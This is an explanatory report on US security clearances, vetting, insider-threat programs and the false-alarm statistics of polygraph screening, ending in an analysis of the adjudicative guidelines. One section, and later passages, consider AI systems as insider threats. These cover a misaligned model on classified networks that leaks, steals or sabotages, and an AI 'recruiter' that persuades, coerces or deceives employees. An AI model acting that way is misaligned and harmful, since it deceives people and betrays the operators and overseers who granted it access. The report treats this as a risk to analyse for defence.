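# Polygraphs, security clearances and insider-threat programs against recruited insiders

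## What vetting is for and how its parts fit together

Personnel vetting is how an employer judges whether it can trust the people who work for it. The United States government vets soldiers, civil servants and contractors' staff, and vets them more closely the more sensitive the post, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, the official page on the current reform of the system. The best-known result is the security clearance, a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. One of the oldest purposes of vetting is to stop foreign intelligence services from having people inside the government, though it also screens out dishonest and careless people. The American system goes back to the early 1950s. In 1953 President Eisenhower ordered an investigation of everyone appointed to a civilian federal job, and his order stayed in force, with amendments, for 64 years.

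### One employee's path

An analyst whom a federal agency wants for a post involving Top Secret material cannot apply for a clearance herself. An agency has to sponsor her, generally after a conditional job offer (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). She then fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, and any drug use or arrests.

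Investigators check an applicant's answers against records and interview people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. The CIA, the FBI and about two dozen other bodies do the rest. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, reports that investigations for the most sensitive tier of posts, which includes those requiring a Top Secret clearance, took 82 days on average in the quarter to June 2026 (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026).

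She may well start work before the investigators finish, because an agency can make a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. In its *Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the council estimates that roughly 80% of people in vetting start this way, though only about half of agencies had sent in data the quarter before.

An adjudicator then reads the file and uses published criteria to decide whether she is eligible. Most agencies adjudicate their own staff, but the Defense Department is so large that DCSA makes 85% of all clearance decisions, according to the agency's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Some posts also require a polygraph, in which an examiner records her breathing, sweating and pulse while she answers questions. Many cleared people never take one. The executive order that governs the process provides for polygraphs only "as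 applicable", according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

She can read particular material once she has signed a nondisclosure agreement and her duties give her a need to know it. The checks continue for as long as she holds the clearance. For decades they were periodic reinvestigations, in which she would undergo a new background investigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering these, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. It now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert a security officer when they find a possible problem.

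At work she also comes under her agency's insider-threat program, the office that combines computer monitoring, personnel records and colleagues' reports. Executive Order 13587 made such programs compulsory in 2011, and a 2012 White House memorandum added a duty to monitor what users do on classified networks, according to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The program's staff look for what the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) calls anomalies. These might include a burst of printing at midnight or searches on subjects outside her job. If something looks wrong, they open an inquiry. Most inquiries can end with an innocent explanation, but others can lead to the loss of her clearance or go to the FBI as a suspected espionage case.

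### Insiders, handlers and people who do not know

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, which includes an analyst on her first day and a cleaner with a building pass. Some writers use the word only for people who misuse that access. Britain's technical authority for personnel security did so until 2023, when it widened its definition to cover anyone who has or once had authorised access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, note that the official British term for those who pose a danger is now "insider threat", but they prefer to use "insider" in the narrower sense of a person who betrays trust. Because definitions differ, figures for "insiders" from different authors may count different people.

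A recruited insider knowingly serves an outside party against the organisation. The handler directs the insider and receives what the insider supplies, and in the classic case is an officer of a foreign intelligence service. A clerk who walks into an embassy and offers documents counts as recruited once the embassy accepts and starts giving instructions. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders backed by a capable outside organisation can do the greatest harm.

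An unwitting insider does harm by mistake or because someone has deceived them. Official American definitions cover both witting and unwitting insiders. The National Insider Threat Task Force includes anyone who misuses or betrays access "wittingly or unwittingly", and *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also counts complacent acts. That breadth suits a policy concerned with losses, but it groups two very different problems under one name, since an employee tricked into believing she is helping the IT department has no guilty secret for an interviewer to draw out.

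### Clearance levels and how many people hold one

Clearances have three levels, based on the harm a leak would do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Two further categories restrict access within these levels, usually at the top. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover highly sensitive projects. Both have stricter standards and require a deeper investigation. The president, the vice president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance, because the Constitution alone sets the qualifications for their offices.

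The number of Americans who hold a clearance depends on whether one counts everyone eligible for access to classified information or only those "in access", whom an agency has briefed in. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives the last official count by level that ODNI has made public. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible, 1,384,060 of them at Top Secret, and 2,949,756 were in access. Those eligible but not in access were mostly people whom the military might need to brief at short notice.

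The latest official total is larger, at about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, according to GAO. Roughly 5 million of those people were in or working for the Defense Department. The total also includes people eligible for sensitive posts that may involve no classified material. For early fiscal year 2026, the trade site ClearanceJobs reads an official chart as showing about 5.5 million eligible people in the Defense Department's population alone, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million have access to classified information. That chart omits four large intelligence agencies and still counts some people who have left.

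These totals are imprecise. When GAO checked 305 of the statistics that ODNI uses to oversee the clearance process, including counts of cleared people, it found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. The published data support only a rough estimate of four to six million eligible people, perhaps half of whom currently have access. The size of this population matters for everything that follows because spies are a tiny fraction of it.

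### Why people spy

The usual account of why people spy is MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the acronym to the memoirs of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

*Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) illustrates money with Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Ankara during the Second World War, who sold the Germans photographs of secret papers at £15,000 a roll. Its example of ideology is Fritz Kolbe, a German official who passed documents to the Americans during the same war. Coercion can mean blackmail over an affair, or pressure on relatives who live under the recruiting government. For ego, Payne and Mienie (2023) cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow and disdained the bureau. They add a fifth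 motive, grievance, with the example of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States partly because he felt cheated of a promotion.

MICE works well enough for describing people whose motives are already known, but much less well for finding them. Plenty of loyal employees want money or hold a grudge, and a real agent usually has several motives at once, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* observes. MICE also leaves out what the recruiter does. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal, proposed supplementing it with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. One of these is reciprocity, the feeling that you owe something to a person who has solved a problem for you.

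Clyde Conrad, a US Army sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, recruited other soldiers into his spy ring. Camp writes that he looked for young soldiers who wanted money and had already shown that they would break rules. He first asked one of them, Roderick Ramsay, for small favours, such as photographing the people he met and carrying cash across a border. Ramsay stole classified documents later, when he was already compromised. A background investigator looks for much the same traits as Conrad did, but to screen out the people who have them.

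The timing of recruitment matters as much as the motive. Ana Montes had agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so there was something to find when she applied. Other spies are recruited after they are hired. Hungarian military intelligence recruited Zoltan Szabo in 1971, when he was already a US Army staff sergeant, and by 1975 Szabo had recruited Conrad, who was then in charge of classified documents for an infantry division. No investigation of Conrad at enlistment could have found ties to Hungarian intelligence, because he had none yet.

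Many insiders who become spies seek out a buyer themselves. A Defense Department training sheet, DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered. The figure covers only identified spies, and volunteers may be easier or harder to catch than those a professional selected and trained. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the typical case begins with a foreign recruiter persuading an insider.

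### Four things a control can look for

Executive Order 12968, which has set the basic standard for clearances since 1995, requires loyalty, honesty, sound judgment, and freedom from conflicting allegiances and "potential for coercion". No record or instrument directly measures these qualities of character. In practice, a security office can look for four things.

- **A tie to a foreign power**: relatives, money or contacts that link the person to another state, up to and including a relationship with its intelligence service.
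- **A personal weakness**: debt, addiction, resentment or an embarrassing secret, anything that would give a recruiter a hold.
- **Concealment**: the person is hiding something, whether a bank account, a meeting or an answer on a form.
- **The harmful act**: copying, removing or passing on information, or sabotage.

The four kinds of evidence differ in when they appear and how much they prove. A weakness may exist years before any espionage, but weaknesses are also common among honest people. A tie is visible at hiring if the person was born abroad or has already been recruited, but may be absent if the person turns to espionage later. Concealment begins only once the person has something to hide. The act is the strongest evidence, but it comes last, when some of the damage may already be done.

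| Control | Tie to a foreign power | Personal weakness | Concealment | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form and investigation | Main target | Main target | Where records contradict answers | Past offences only |
| Clearance decision | Weighs what investigators found | Weighs what investigators found | Weighs false or missing answers | Weighs past offences |
| Polygraph screening | Questions on secret contacts | Questions on crime or drugs in some tests | Main target | Questions on past espionage or leaks |
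| Continuous vetting | Some, such as foreign travel | Main target: arrests, debts | Events the person failed to report | Rarely |
| Colleagues' reports | Sometimes | Main target | Unexplained wealth, odd stories | Sometimes |
| Computer monitoring | Rarely | Rarely | Attempts to cover tracks | Main target |
| Inquiry after an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Conrad ring left traces under all four headings. Szabo was born in Hungary, where his parents still lived, and the Hungarians promised to treat them well. Ramsay smoked marijuana two or three times a week. Conrad had new furniture and a collection of gold coins that he could not have bought on a sergeant's pay. The ring's members carried documents out of the building. Each fact fell under a different control, and only someone who put them together would have seen a spy ring, which is the argument for a program that pools them.

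How well each control detects the people it is meant to detect is a separate question. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to personnel security, concede that many of its established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

### AI recruiters and AI insiders

Governments built these controls with foreign intelligence services in mind. An AI recruiter is an AI system that wins over or directs an insider for ends its operators did not intend. The question is whether the same controls would find an insider whom such a system had persuaded, paid, coerced or deceived. That person might have no tie to a foreign power and, if deceived, might not know they had anything to hide.

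Most writing on AI and insider risk treats the AI system itself as the insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that a model with authorised access to government networks can leak, steal or sabotage much as an employee can, and that agencies should test and monitor it accordingly. Martin and Mercer make a similar case. Both papers propose controls on the machine, because the machine has the access. An AI recruiter only needs a way to communicate with somebody who has access, so the control has to work on that person. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, where the people who use them hold clearances, so one system could be both insider and recruiter.

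## Estimating false alarms before screening anyone

Before testing anyone, a security office that plans to screen its whole staff for spies can estimate how many loyal employees it will accuse. The calculation is the same for a polygraph, a questionnaire or software that raises computer alerts.

The estimate starts from the base rate, the share of people in the group who are spies. Sensitivity is the share of spies whom the test flags. A false positive is an innocent person whom the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Most tests produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the office flags a person. With a strict threshold, the office flags people on slighter evidence than with a lenient one, so it catches more spies but also flags more innocent people.

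What the office wants to know is how likely a flagged person is to be a spy. It is easy to confuse this with sensitivity, but a test that flags 80% of spies does not make a flagged person 80% likely to be one. Bayes' rule gives the right figure: take the spies whom the test flags and divide by everyone whom it flags. With p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

P(spy | flagged) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

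The second term in the denominator is the share of all staff who are innocent but whom the test flags. When spies are very rare, this term is much larger than the first.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US Department of Energy, which was polygraphing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The review committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At a strict threshold, the test flags 8 of the spies and 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 16% of the innocent. Bayes' rule then gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), which is about 0.005, so a flagged employee has a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy, and the test results alone cannot show which of those flagged are spies.

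The committee also worked out what happens at more lenient thresholds. The last two columns here follow from its counts.

| Threshold | Spies flagged, of 10 | Innocent people flagged, of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged person is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (80% sensitivity) | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Middle (50% sensitivity) | 5 | 340 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 1,900 |
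| Lenient (20% sensitivity) | 2 | 39 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,200 |

The lenient test flags only 39 innocent people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass it. It still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% an office would get right by testing nobody and declaring everyone innocent. The committee therefore refused to use "percent correct" as a measure of accuracy.

Before any test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing the lenient test lowers that only slightly, to about 1 in 1,200. Yet after talking with several agencies, the committee believed that many officials there regarded anyone who passed a polygraph as "cleared".

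All these figures are too favorable to the polygraph, because they assume an accuracy index of 0.90, which the National Research Council thought polygraph screening was highly unlikely to reach in the field. An index of 0.90 means that, given one liar and one truthful person picked at random, the test would rank the liar as more suspicious 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. If the index is 0.80 and the office still wants to catch 8 of the 10 spies, it will flag about 3,600 innocent people. At 0.70 it will flag about 5,100, more than half of the loyal staff. The exact numbers depend on a simple assumption about how scores are distributed, and the Council advised readers not to take them literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

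A flagged person is much more likely to be guilty in a criminal inquiry where half the suspects are guilty. If an examiner gives 10,000 such suspects the same test at the same strict threshold, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so a flagged suspect has an 83% chance of being guilty. A detective may honestly conclude that the test works, even though a security officer who accused everyone it flagged when screening employees would be wrong 199 times out of 200.

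### Why the base rate matters more than accuracy

The committee summed up the trade-off in what it called the false positive index, the number of innocent people whom a test flags for each guilty person it flags. In the symbols above:

false positive index = (f / s) × ((1 − p) / p)

The chance that a flagged person is guilty is 1 divided by (1 + the index). Accuracy and threshold affect only the first factor, f / s. The base rate alone fixes the second, which is 1 when half the group is guilty and 999 when 1 person in 1,000 is. An appendix by the National Research Council gives values of the index for a test that catches 80% of the guilty:

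| Base rate | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.70 | Accuracy 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |

(The 208 differs from the 200 in the worked example because of rounding.) The index grows by a factor of about three and a half across a row, from a good test to one not much better than guessing, and by a factor of about a thousand down a column. The poor test flags fewer than one innocent person for each guilty one among criminal suspects, while the good test flags about 200 among laboratory staff.

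This holds for the range of accuracy that anyone expects of a lie detector. Only a vastly better test would escape the problem. To catch 8 in 10 spies while accusing only one innocent person for each spy it caught, a test could flag no more than about 8 innocent people in every 10,000, compared with about 1,600 for the test in the example.

Testing fewer people doesn't help much either. A 2002 commission on FBI security, led by former director William Webster, recommended polygraphs only for staff who could do the most damage and argued that this would minimise the risk of false positives. As the National Research Council replied, a smaller program produces fewer false positives in total, but each innocent person tested runs the same risk. The ratio of false positives to spies caught improves only if the smaller group contains a larger proportion of spies.

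The base rate also affects where the threshold ought to be. In decision theory, an office that wants to keep the total cost of its errors as low as possible should flag a person when

P(score | spy) / P(score | innocent) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed spy)

The right-hand side rises when spies are rare, so the office should demand stronger evidence, but it falls if the office believes one missed spy would be catastrophic. If 1 in 1,000 people screened is a spy, the two effects cancel when the office considers a missed spy about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Officials may well think that about a nuclear weapons laboratory, but the committee saw no scientific way to measure lost secrets and ruined careers on the same scale, and advised against using such a formula to set policy.

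### A second test for the people flagged

Offices rarely dismiss someone on one test result. They look again, which can help a good deal. Suppose that everyone who fails the strict test takes another of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's. The second test flags 80% of the 8 spies and 16% of the 1,598 innocent people, which leaves about 6 spies and 256 innocent people. Someone who has failed both tests has a 1 in 40 chance of being a spy, up from 1 in 200. However, the second test also clears one or two spies whom the first had caught.

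This applies a general rule that the National Research Council takes from medical diagnosis. If a person must fail every test in a series to be flagged, and the tests are independent, the sensitivities multiply (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and so do the false positive rates (0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026). Two strict tests in a row do better than one test at the middle threshold, which flagged 5 spies and 340 innocent people, because an independent test adds information, while moving a threshold only reclassifies the same scores. If an office instead flagged anyone who failed either test, it would catch nine or ten of the spies but also flag about 2,900 innocent people.

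These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, and repeating the same kind of test is a poor way to achieve that. An employee whose pulse jumps at a question about espionage because she is afraid of being suspected will probably react the same way on a second test, perhaps more strongly now that she has failed once. A spy who stayed calm enough to pass may stay calm again. If the second test always agreed with the first, the same 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people would fail again, and the retest would add no information. The number of innocent people who fail both polygraphs lies somewhere between 256 and 1,598, but the National Research Council found little research on how consistently a common type of polygraph test gives the same person the same result. Examiners who know the first result can make the tests even less independent, since they may read the new charts to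 match.

A different kind of evidence, such as a check of someone's finances, is more nearly independent of the first polygraph than a second polygraph would be. Nervousness does not change a bank balance, so the financial check can correct an error that a second polygraph would repeat.

Doctors follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, which is more invasive and more accurate. The committee found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph, only an ordinary investigation. At the Department of Energy, as the committee understood it, further investigation almost always cleared people who failed without confessing. A disciplined spy who admitted nothing would probably have been cleared too.

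### Estimating how many spies there are

Nobody knows the base rate of spies in an agency, because uncaught spies can't be counted. Known cases give a floor, and a generous multiplier gives a rough ceiling. The National Research Council suggested allowing for ten times as many major threats as the press had reported, to cover people caught in secret or never caught. It also noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. That gives a floor of 1 in 100,000 and, with the same multiplier, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. At those rates, the strict test would flag between 2,000 and 20,000 innocent people for every spy.

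The multiplier of ten is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if the guess is badly wrong. One employee in six would have to be a spy for the strict test to flag as many spies as innocent people. The worked example's rate of 1 in 1,000 is itself on the high side, since it would mean 5,000 spies among the roughly five million Americans eligible for a clearance or a sensitive post.

The base rate also depends on what the office is looking for, and agencies have been vague about that. Of the first 2,000 people whom the Department of Energy screened, 85 reacted strongly enough to need more testing. All 85 admitted minor lapses, such as "pillow talk", and examiners then cleared them. If the test was meant to find spies, all 85 were false positives, assuming none was hiding something worse. Some officials preferred to count them as successes. But the committee had often heard that almost everyone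 with a clearance has committed at least one minor breach. If so, the base rate for minor breaches is near 100%, and the test missed most of the other 1,915 people.

### Whether a lenient test still deters

Few people failed polygraphs at the agencies the committee studied, which suggests that these agencies had mostly chosen lenient thresholds. In one set of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, the Defense Department reported significant responses or substantive information from 290 people, about 3%. The FBI polygraphed some 700 staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, and its director said that fewer than 1% had unresolved results. Nearly everyone who fails is innocent, so the failure rate shows roughly where the threshold lies, and the National Research Council used this to estimate the tests' sensitivity. With an accuracy index of 0.80, the Defense Department's program would catch about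 25% of major spies and the FBI's about 13%. If each test had a 13% chance of catching a spy, a spy who took three tests would have roughly a two in three chance of passing them all, even if the tests were independent.

Supporters of such programs can answer that the programs are also meant to deter spying, and that a polygraph can do this even if it doesn't detect lies. Someone who expects a polygraph may never apply for the job, may decide against selling secrets, or may resign before the next test. This works only if people believe that the machine detects lies and that failing has serious consequences. It also helps if they don't know the threshold, because the test is unlikely to deter people who know that nobody fails it.

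The National Research Council found many anecdotes but no direct research on whether polygraphs deter anything. The most striking anecdote concerned John Walker, a retired Navy man who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. According to the story, his handlers told him to rise only as far as he could without a polygraph, to spy from there, and to refuse or retire from any post that required one. If the story is true, polygraph requirements kept Walker out of some jobs, which was useful if those were the most sensitive ones, but they did not stop him from spying in other jobs.

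The remaining evidence is by analogy. Speed traps deter drivers best when they are frequent and unpredictable, and drug use in the US armed services was lower after random testing began, which suggests that surprise polygraphs would deter more than scheduled ones. An experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978) at least shows that belief in a lie detector can change what people do. They gave students advance help with a test and later asked about it. Thirteen of the 20 students wired to a fake lie detector admitted having had help, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without it. But admitting to cheating in a laboratory is very different from deciding not to become a spy.

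Fear of a false accusation can deter good applicants as well as bad ones, and the committee had heard suggestions that staff may watch their colleagues less closely where everyone takes a polygraph. The deterrent benefit may also shrink as more people learn how often the test is wrong.

The committee accepted that polygraph screening probably deters some people, but judged it too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said national security was "too important to be left to such a blunt instrument" (National Academies, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening*, 2002). The Department of Energy at first kept its program, but on 30 October 2006 it stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause (Cumming, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2007).

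## Deciding who gets a clearance

Much of the wording that adjudicators apply in clearance cases concerns foreign countries and foreign contacts. This raises the question of how they should treat a recruiter who is domestic or not human.

### The form, the records and the interview

Applicants fill in either Standard Form 86 or its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. Agencies still accepted both in April 2026. That month, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) required contractors' cleared staff to submit an updated form every five years, whatever their clearance level.

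Applicants report foreign ties in several sections of Standard Form 86. According to a guide for applicants, *‘Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation’*, Section 17 includes a question about people the applicant lives with, and Section 18 lists 16 kinds of relative. Grandparents, aunts, uncles and cousins are not on the list. An applicant therefore lists a foreign grandmother in Section 19, which covers other foreign contacts, and only if the relationship is close enough to count. An honest applicant can easily get this wrong. If officials conclude that an applicant left out a relative deliberately, the omission may count against the applicant more than the relative would have.

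Investigators then check employment and finances and interview the applicant, among other steps. If they skip one of these entirely, or fail to cover six months or more of the most recent five years, the agency can still grant the clearance but has to record an exception. These checks work best on things that leave a record, such as debts, arrests and previous jobs. If an applicant does not mention a private relationship, or has already been recruited by a foreign service, investigators will usually find out only if somebody else knows about it.

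DCSA has begun to use AI for part of this work. An official there described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Investigations for the most sensitive posts still take nearly three months on average, so the speedup in the headline can apply only to some steps or some cases so far.

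### How adjudicators use the thirteen guidelines

ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017) sets the clearance criteria that all executive agencies must use for employees and contractors. The Director of National Intelligence signed it on 10 December 2016, and it took effect on 8 June 2017. The Department of Energy noted, when it updated its own rules to match, that the directive replaced guidelines dating from 1997.

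The directive still appears to be in force in late 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cited it in mid-2026 as the common standard for people with access to classified information, and no successor seems to have appeared. The process around it has changed more than the criteria have. For instance, the directive still makes an exception for people whose periodic reinvestigation is overdue, though DCSA has stopped most reinvestigations.

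The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each has a general statement of the concern and lists of disqualifying and mitigating conditions. Disqualifying conditions are facts that "could raise a security concern". They don't automatically bar someone from a clearance, because the adjudicator has to consider whether any mitigating conditions resolve the concern.

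Under the financial guideline, for example, inability to pay debts is a disqualifying condition. It matters less if the debts came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the person acted responsibly, or if they are keeping to a repayment plan. Unexplained wealth is also disqualifying, because the money may come from crime, including espionage. Proof of a legal source, such as an inheritance, mitigates this concern.

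The adjudicator then makes what officials call a whole-person judgment, weighing all reliable information about the applicant, good and bad. The factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old she was at the time, whether she acted voluntarily, and whether anyone could use the conduct to pressure her. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal.

If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it "in favor of the national security", whereas a criminal court resolves reasonable doubt in favor of the defendant. The clearance rule amounts to a strict threshold in the false-alarm calculation. But the directive does not quantify "doubt", so two careful adjudicators could read the same file and disagree.

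A few rules are firmer. An agency cannot clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs or is an addict, and it cannot waive this rule. For access to the most restricted programs, a past prison term of at least a year or a dishonorable discharge also disqualifies someone, though an agency can waive this. An agency may not take action against someone solely because an examiner judged that the polygraph charts showed deception. It needs other significant information, such as an admission.

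Agencies can also approve people who don't fully meet the standards. They may grant a waiver where the benefit clearly outweighs the concern, or attach conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements.

### An invented foreign-influence case

Suppose a naturalized American engineer needs a Secret clearance to work for a defense contractor. Her mother and brother live in a country known for targeting Americans to obtain secrets. She phones her mother every week, and her brother works for a state-owned company. She owns a third of the family's flat, and her share is worth much less than her house and savings in the United States. She has lived in America for twenty years with her American husband and has two children here. She declared all of this on her form.

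Contact with a foreign relative is disqualifying only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, manipulation, pressure or coercion. In this case it probably does, given the country and the brother's employer. The flat might count as a foreign financial interest, but only if it is substantial.

The engineer now has to show that mitigating conditions apply. She can't argue that the contact is casual and infrequent, because she phones every week. She would also struggle to argue that the country and her relatives' positions make a conflict of loyalties unlikely. Her best argument is that her relationships and loyalties in the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would resolve any conflict in its favor. It also helps that the flat is worth little compared with her American assets, because nobody could use it to put much pressure on her.

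An adjudicator could reasonably approve her, perhaps on the condition that she report any approach to her family. Another could refuse, reasoning that her brother's employer could threaten his job and that nobody can be sure what she would do then. If she had deliberately left her brother off the form, she would almost certainly have fared worse. The omission would have counted against her under both foreign influence and personal conduct, and it would have weakened every assurance she gave about her loyalty.

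If the agency refuses her a clearance, it has to offer at least the review procedures in Executive Order 12968. The engineer is entitled to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. She can reply in writing, appear in person at some point and bring a lawyer at her own expense. She can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Contractors' employees such as the engineer normally use a separate system under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), where an administrative judge can hold a hearing and the losing side can appeal to a board. The adjudicative guidelines themselves create no right to go to court.

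### Whether foreign ties should count

People with family abroad often have the languages and local knowledge that intelligence agencies need, and nearly all of them are loyal. Suppose that 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, that half of all spies have close relatives in a rival country, and that 5% of loyal employees do. These figures are invented, and chosen to favor the idea that such ties predict spying. Even so, only about 1 in 100 employees with such relatives would be a spy. An agency that refused all of them would lose 99 loyal people for each spy it kept out, and half the spies would still get in.

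Defenders of the guideline can reply that it is meant to assess whether a foreign government could use an applicant's relatives as leverage, not to detect spies. Even someone who is entirely loyal could be vulnerable in this way. The Hungarians offered Zoltan Szabo good treatment for his parents, and they could have threatened to mistreat them instead. A foreign tie also doesn't lead automatically to refusal. Agencies may not discriminate by national origin, and dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself. Since 2017, people with clearances have been allowed to hold foreign passports and, within limits, to use them, as ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) describes. They must report the passport and use an American one to enter and leave the United States.

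This reply is persuasive about coercion but weaker for spies who volunteer, since they can find a buyer without having relatives abroad. The rule on doubt is also hard on applicants like the engineer, who cannot prove what a foreign government will do to her brother in five years. Nobody can say how many loyal people the guideline keeps out, because nobody finds out how refused applicants would have behaved. The argument extends to recruitment policy, where Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, wants agencies to recognise that adversaries exploit résumés and professional relationships, but without making it harder for agencies to hire the people they need.

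### Recruiters who are not foreign governments

The foreign-influence guideline covers pressure from any foreign "person, group, organization, or government", so it includes a Colombian cartel, a German company and a terrorist group based in Yemen. The directive's definition of a foreign intelligence entity also includes non-state organisations that gather intelligence against the United States. It is harder to say which guideline applies to a recruiter with no foreign connection, and an AI system developed and run by an American company might have none. The table shows how the six most relevant guidelines apply to different recruiters.

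| Guideline | Extremist group | Criminal gang | Company | AI system with no foreign operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Yes, foreign or domestic, if it uses or advocates violence for political ends | If it uses threats or other illegal means to obstruct officials | Only if the insider takes part in espionage or sabotage | Only if the insider takes part in espionage or sabotage |
| Foreign influence | If foreign | If foreign | If foreign | No |
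| Foreign preference | If foreign | If foreign | If foreign | No |
| Personal conduct | If the insider's conduct gives it a hold | Yes, association with criminals is enough | If the insider's conduct gives it a hold | Arguably, if the insider's conduct gives it a hold |
| Outside activities | If foreign, or if it publishes on defense or intelligence | If foreign | If foreign, or if it publishes on defense or intelligence | Unclear |
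| Use of information technology | Only the insider's misuse of computers | Only the insider's misuse of computers | Only the insider's misuse of computers | Only the insider's misuse of computers |

The **Allegiance** guideline best covers domestic extremists. Sympathy with an organisation that uses violence to influence any federal, state or local government in the US can disqualify an applicant, so an adjudicator can act before the applicant has done anything for the group. But the guideline refers to association with "persons or organizations", and an AI system is not obviously either. If an insider sabotaged a government network at an AI system's request, the sabotage itself would count, whoever had asked for it, but only after the damage was done.

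The guidelines on **foreign influence and foreign preference** both require a foreign element. If a foreign intelligence service is using a chatbot to cultivate an analyst, her relationship is really with the service, but this is hard to prove because she may have no idea who runs the chatbot. One condition in the foreign-influence guideline, counterintelligence information that her access may pose an unacceptable risk, is not worded to require a foreign element. It could help in an unusual case, but only after counterintelligence staff had found something, and an applicant could object that it belongs to a guideline about foreigners.

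**Outside activities** covers paid or voluntary work for "any foreign national, organization, or other entity". "Foreign" most naturally applies to all three nouns, since the guideline would otherwise cover work for every shop and charity in America. Grammatically, though, it could apply only to "national", and then "other entity" could include an AI system that pays people to run errands. The guideline also explicitly includes domestic bodies that analyse or publish on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. That could apply to an employee who advises an AI company in the evenings, but not to one who only talks to its product.

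The guideline on **use of information technology** applies regardless of who benefits. Pasting protected information into an unauthorised chatbot is misuse whether a spy, a company or nobody reads it afterwards. Carelessness counts as well as intent, though a minor lapse made only to work more efficiently is easier to excuse. The guideline on finances likewise covers unexplained money regardless of its source. Both can catch what a recruited insider does or receives, but neither helps much before the recruitment has begun to work.

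### Manipulation by any "individual or group"

The condition most likely to close the gap is in the personal-conduct guideline. It covers conduct, or concealment of conduct, that leaves a person open to exploitation, manipulation or duress by "a foreign intelligence entity or other individual or group". That wording doesn't require the manipulator to be foreign, so a domestic gang, an American company or a former partner would qualify.

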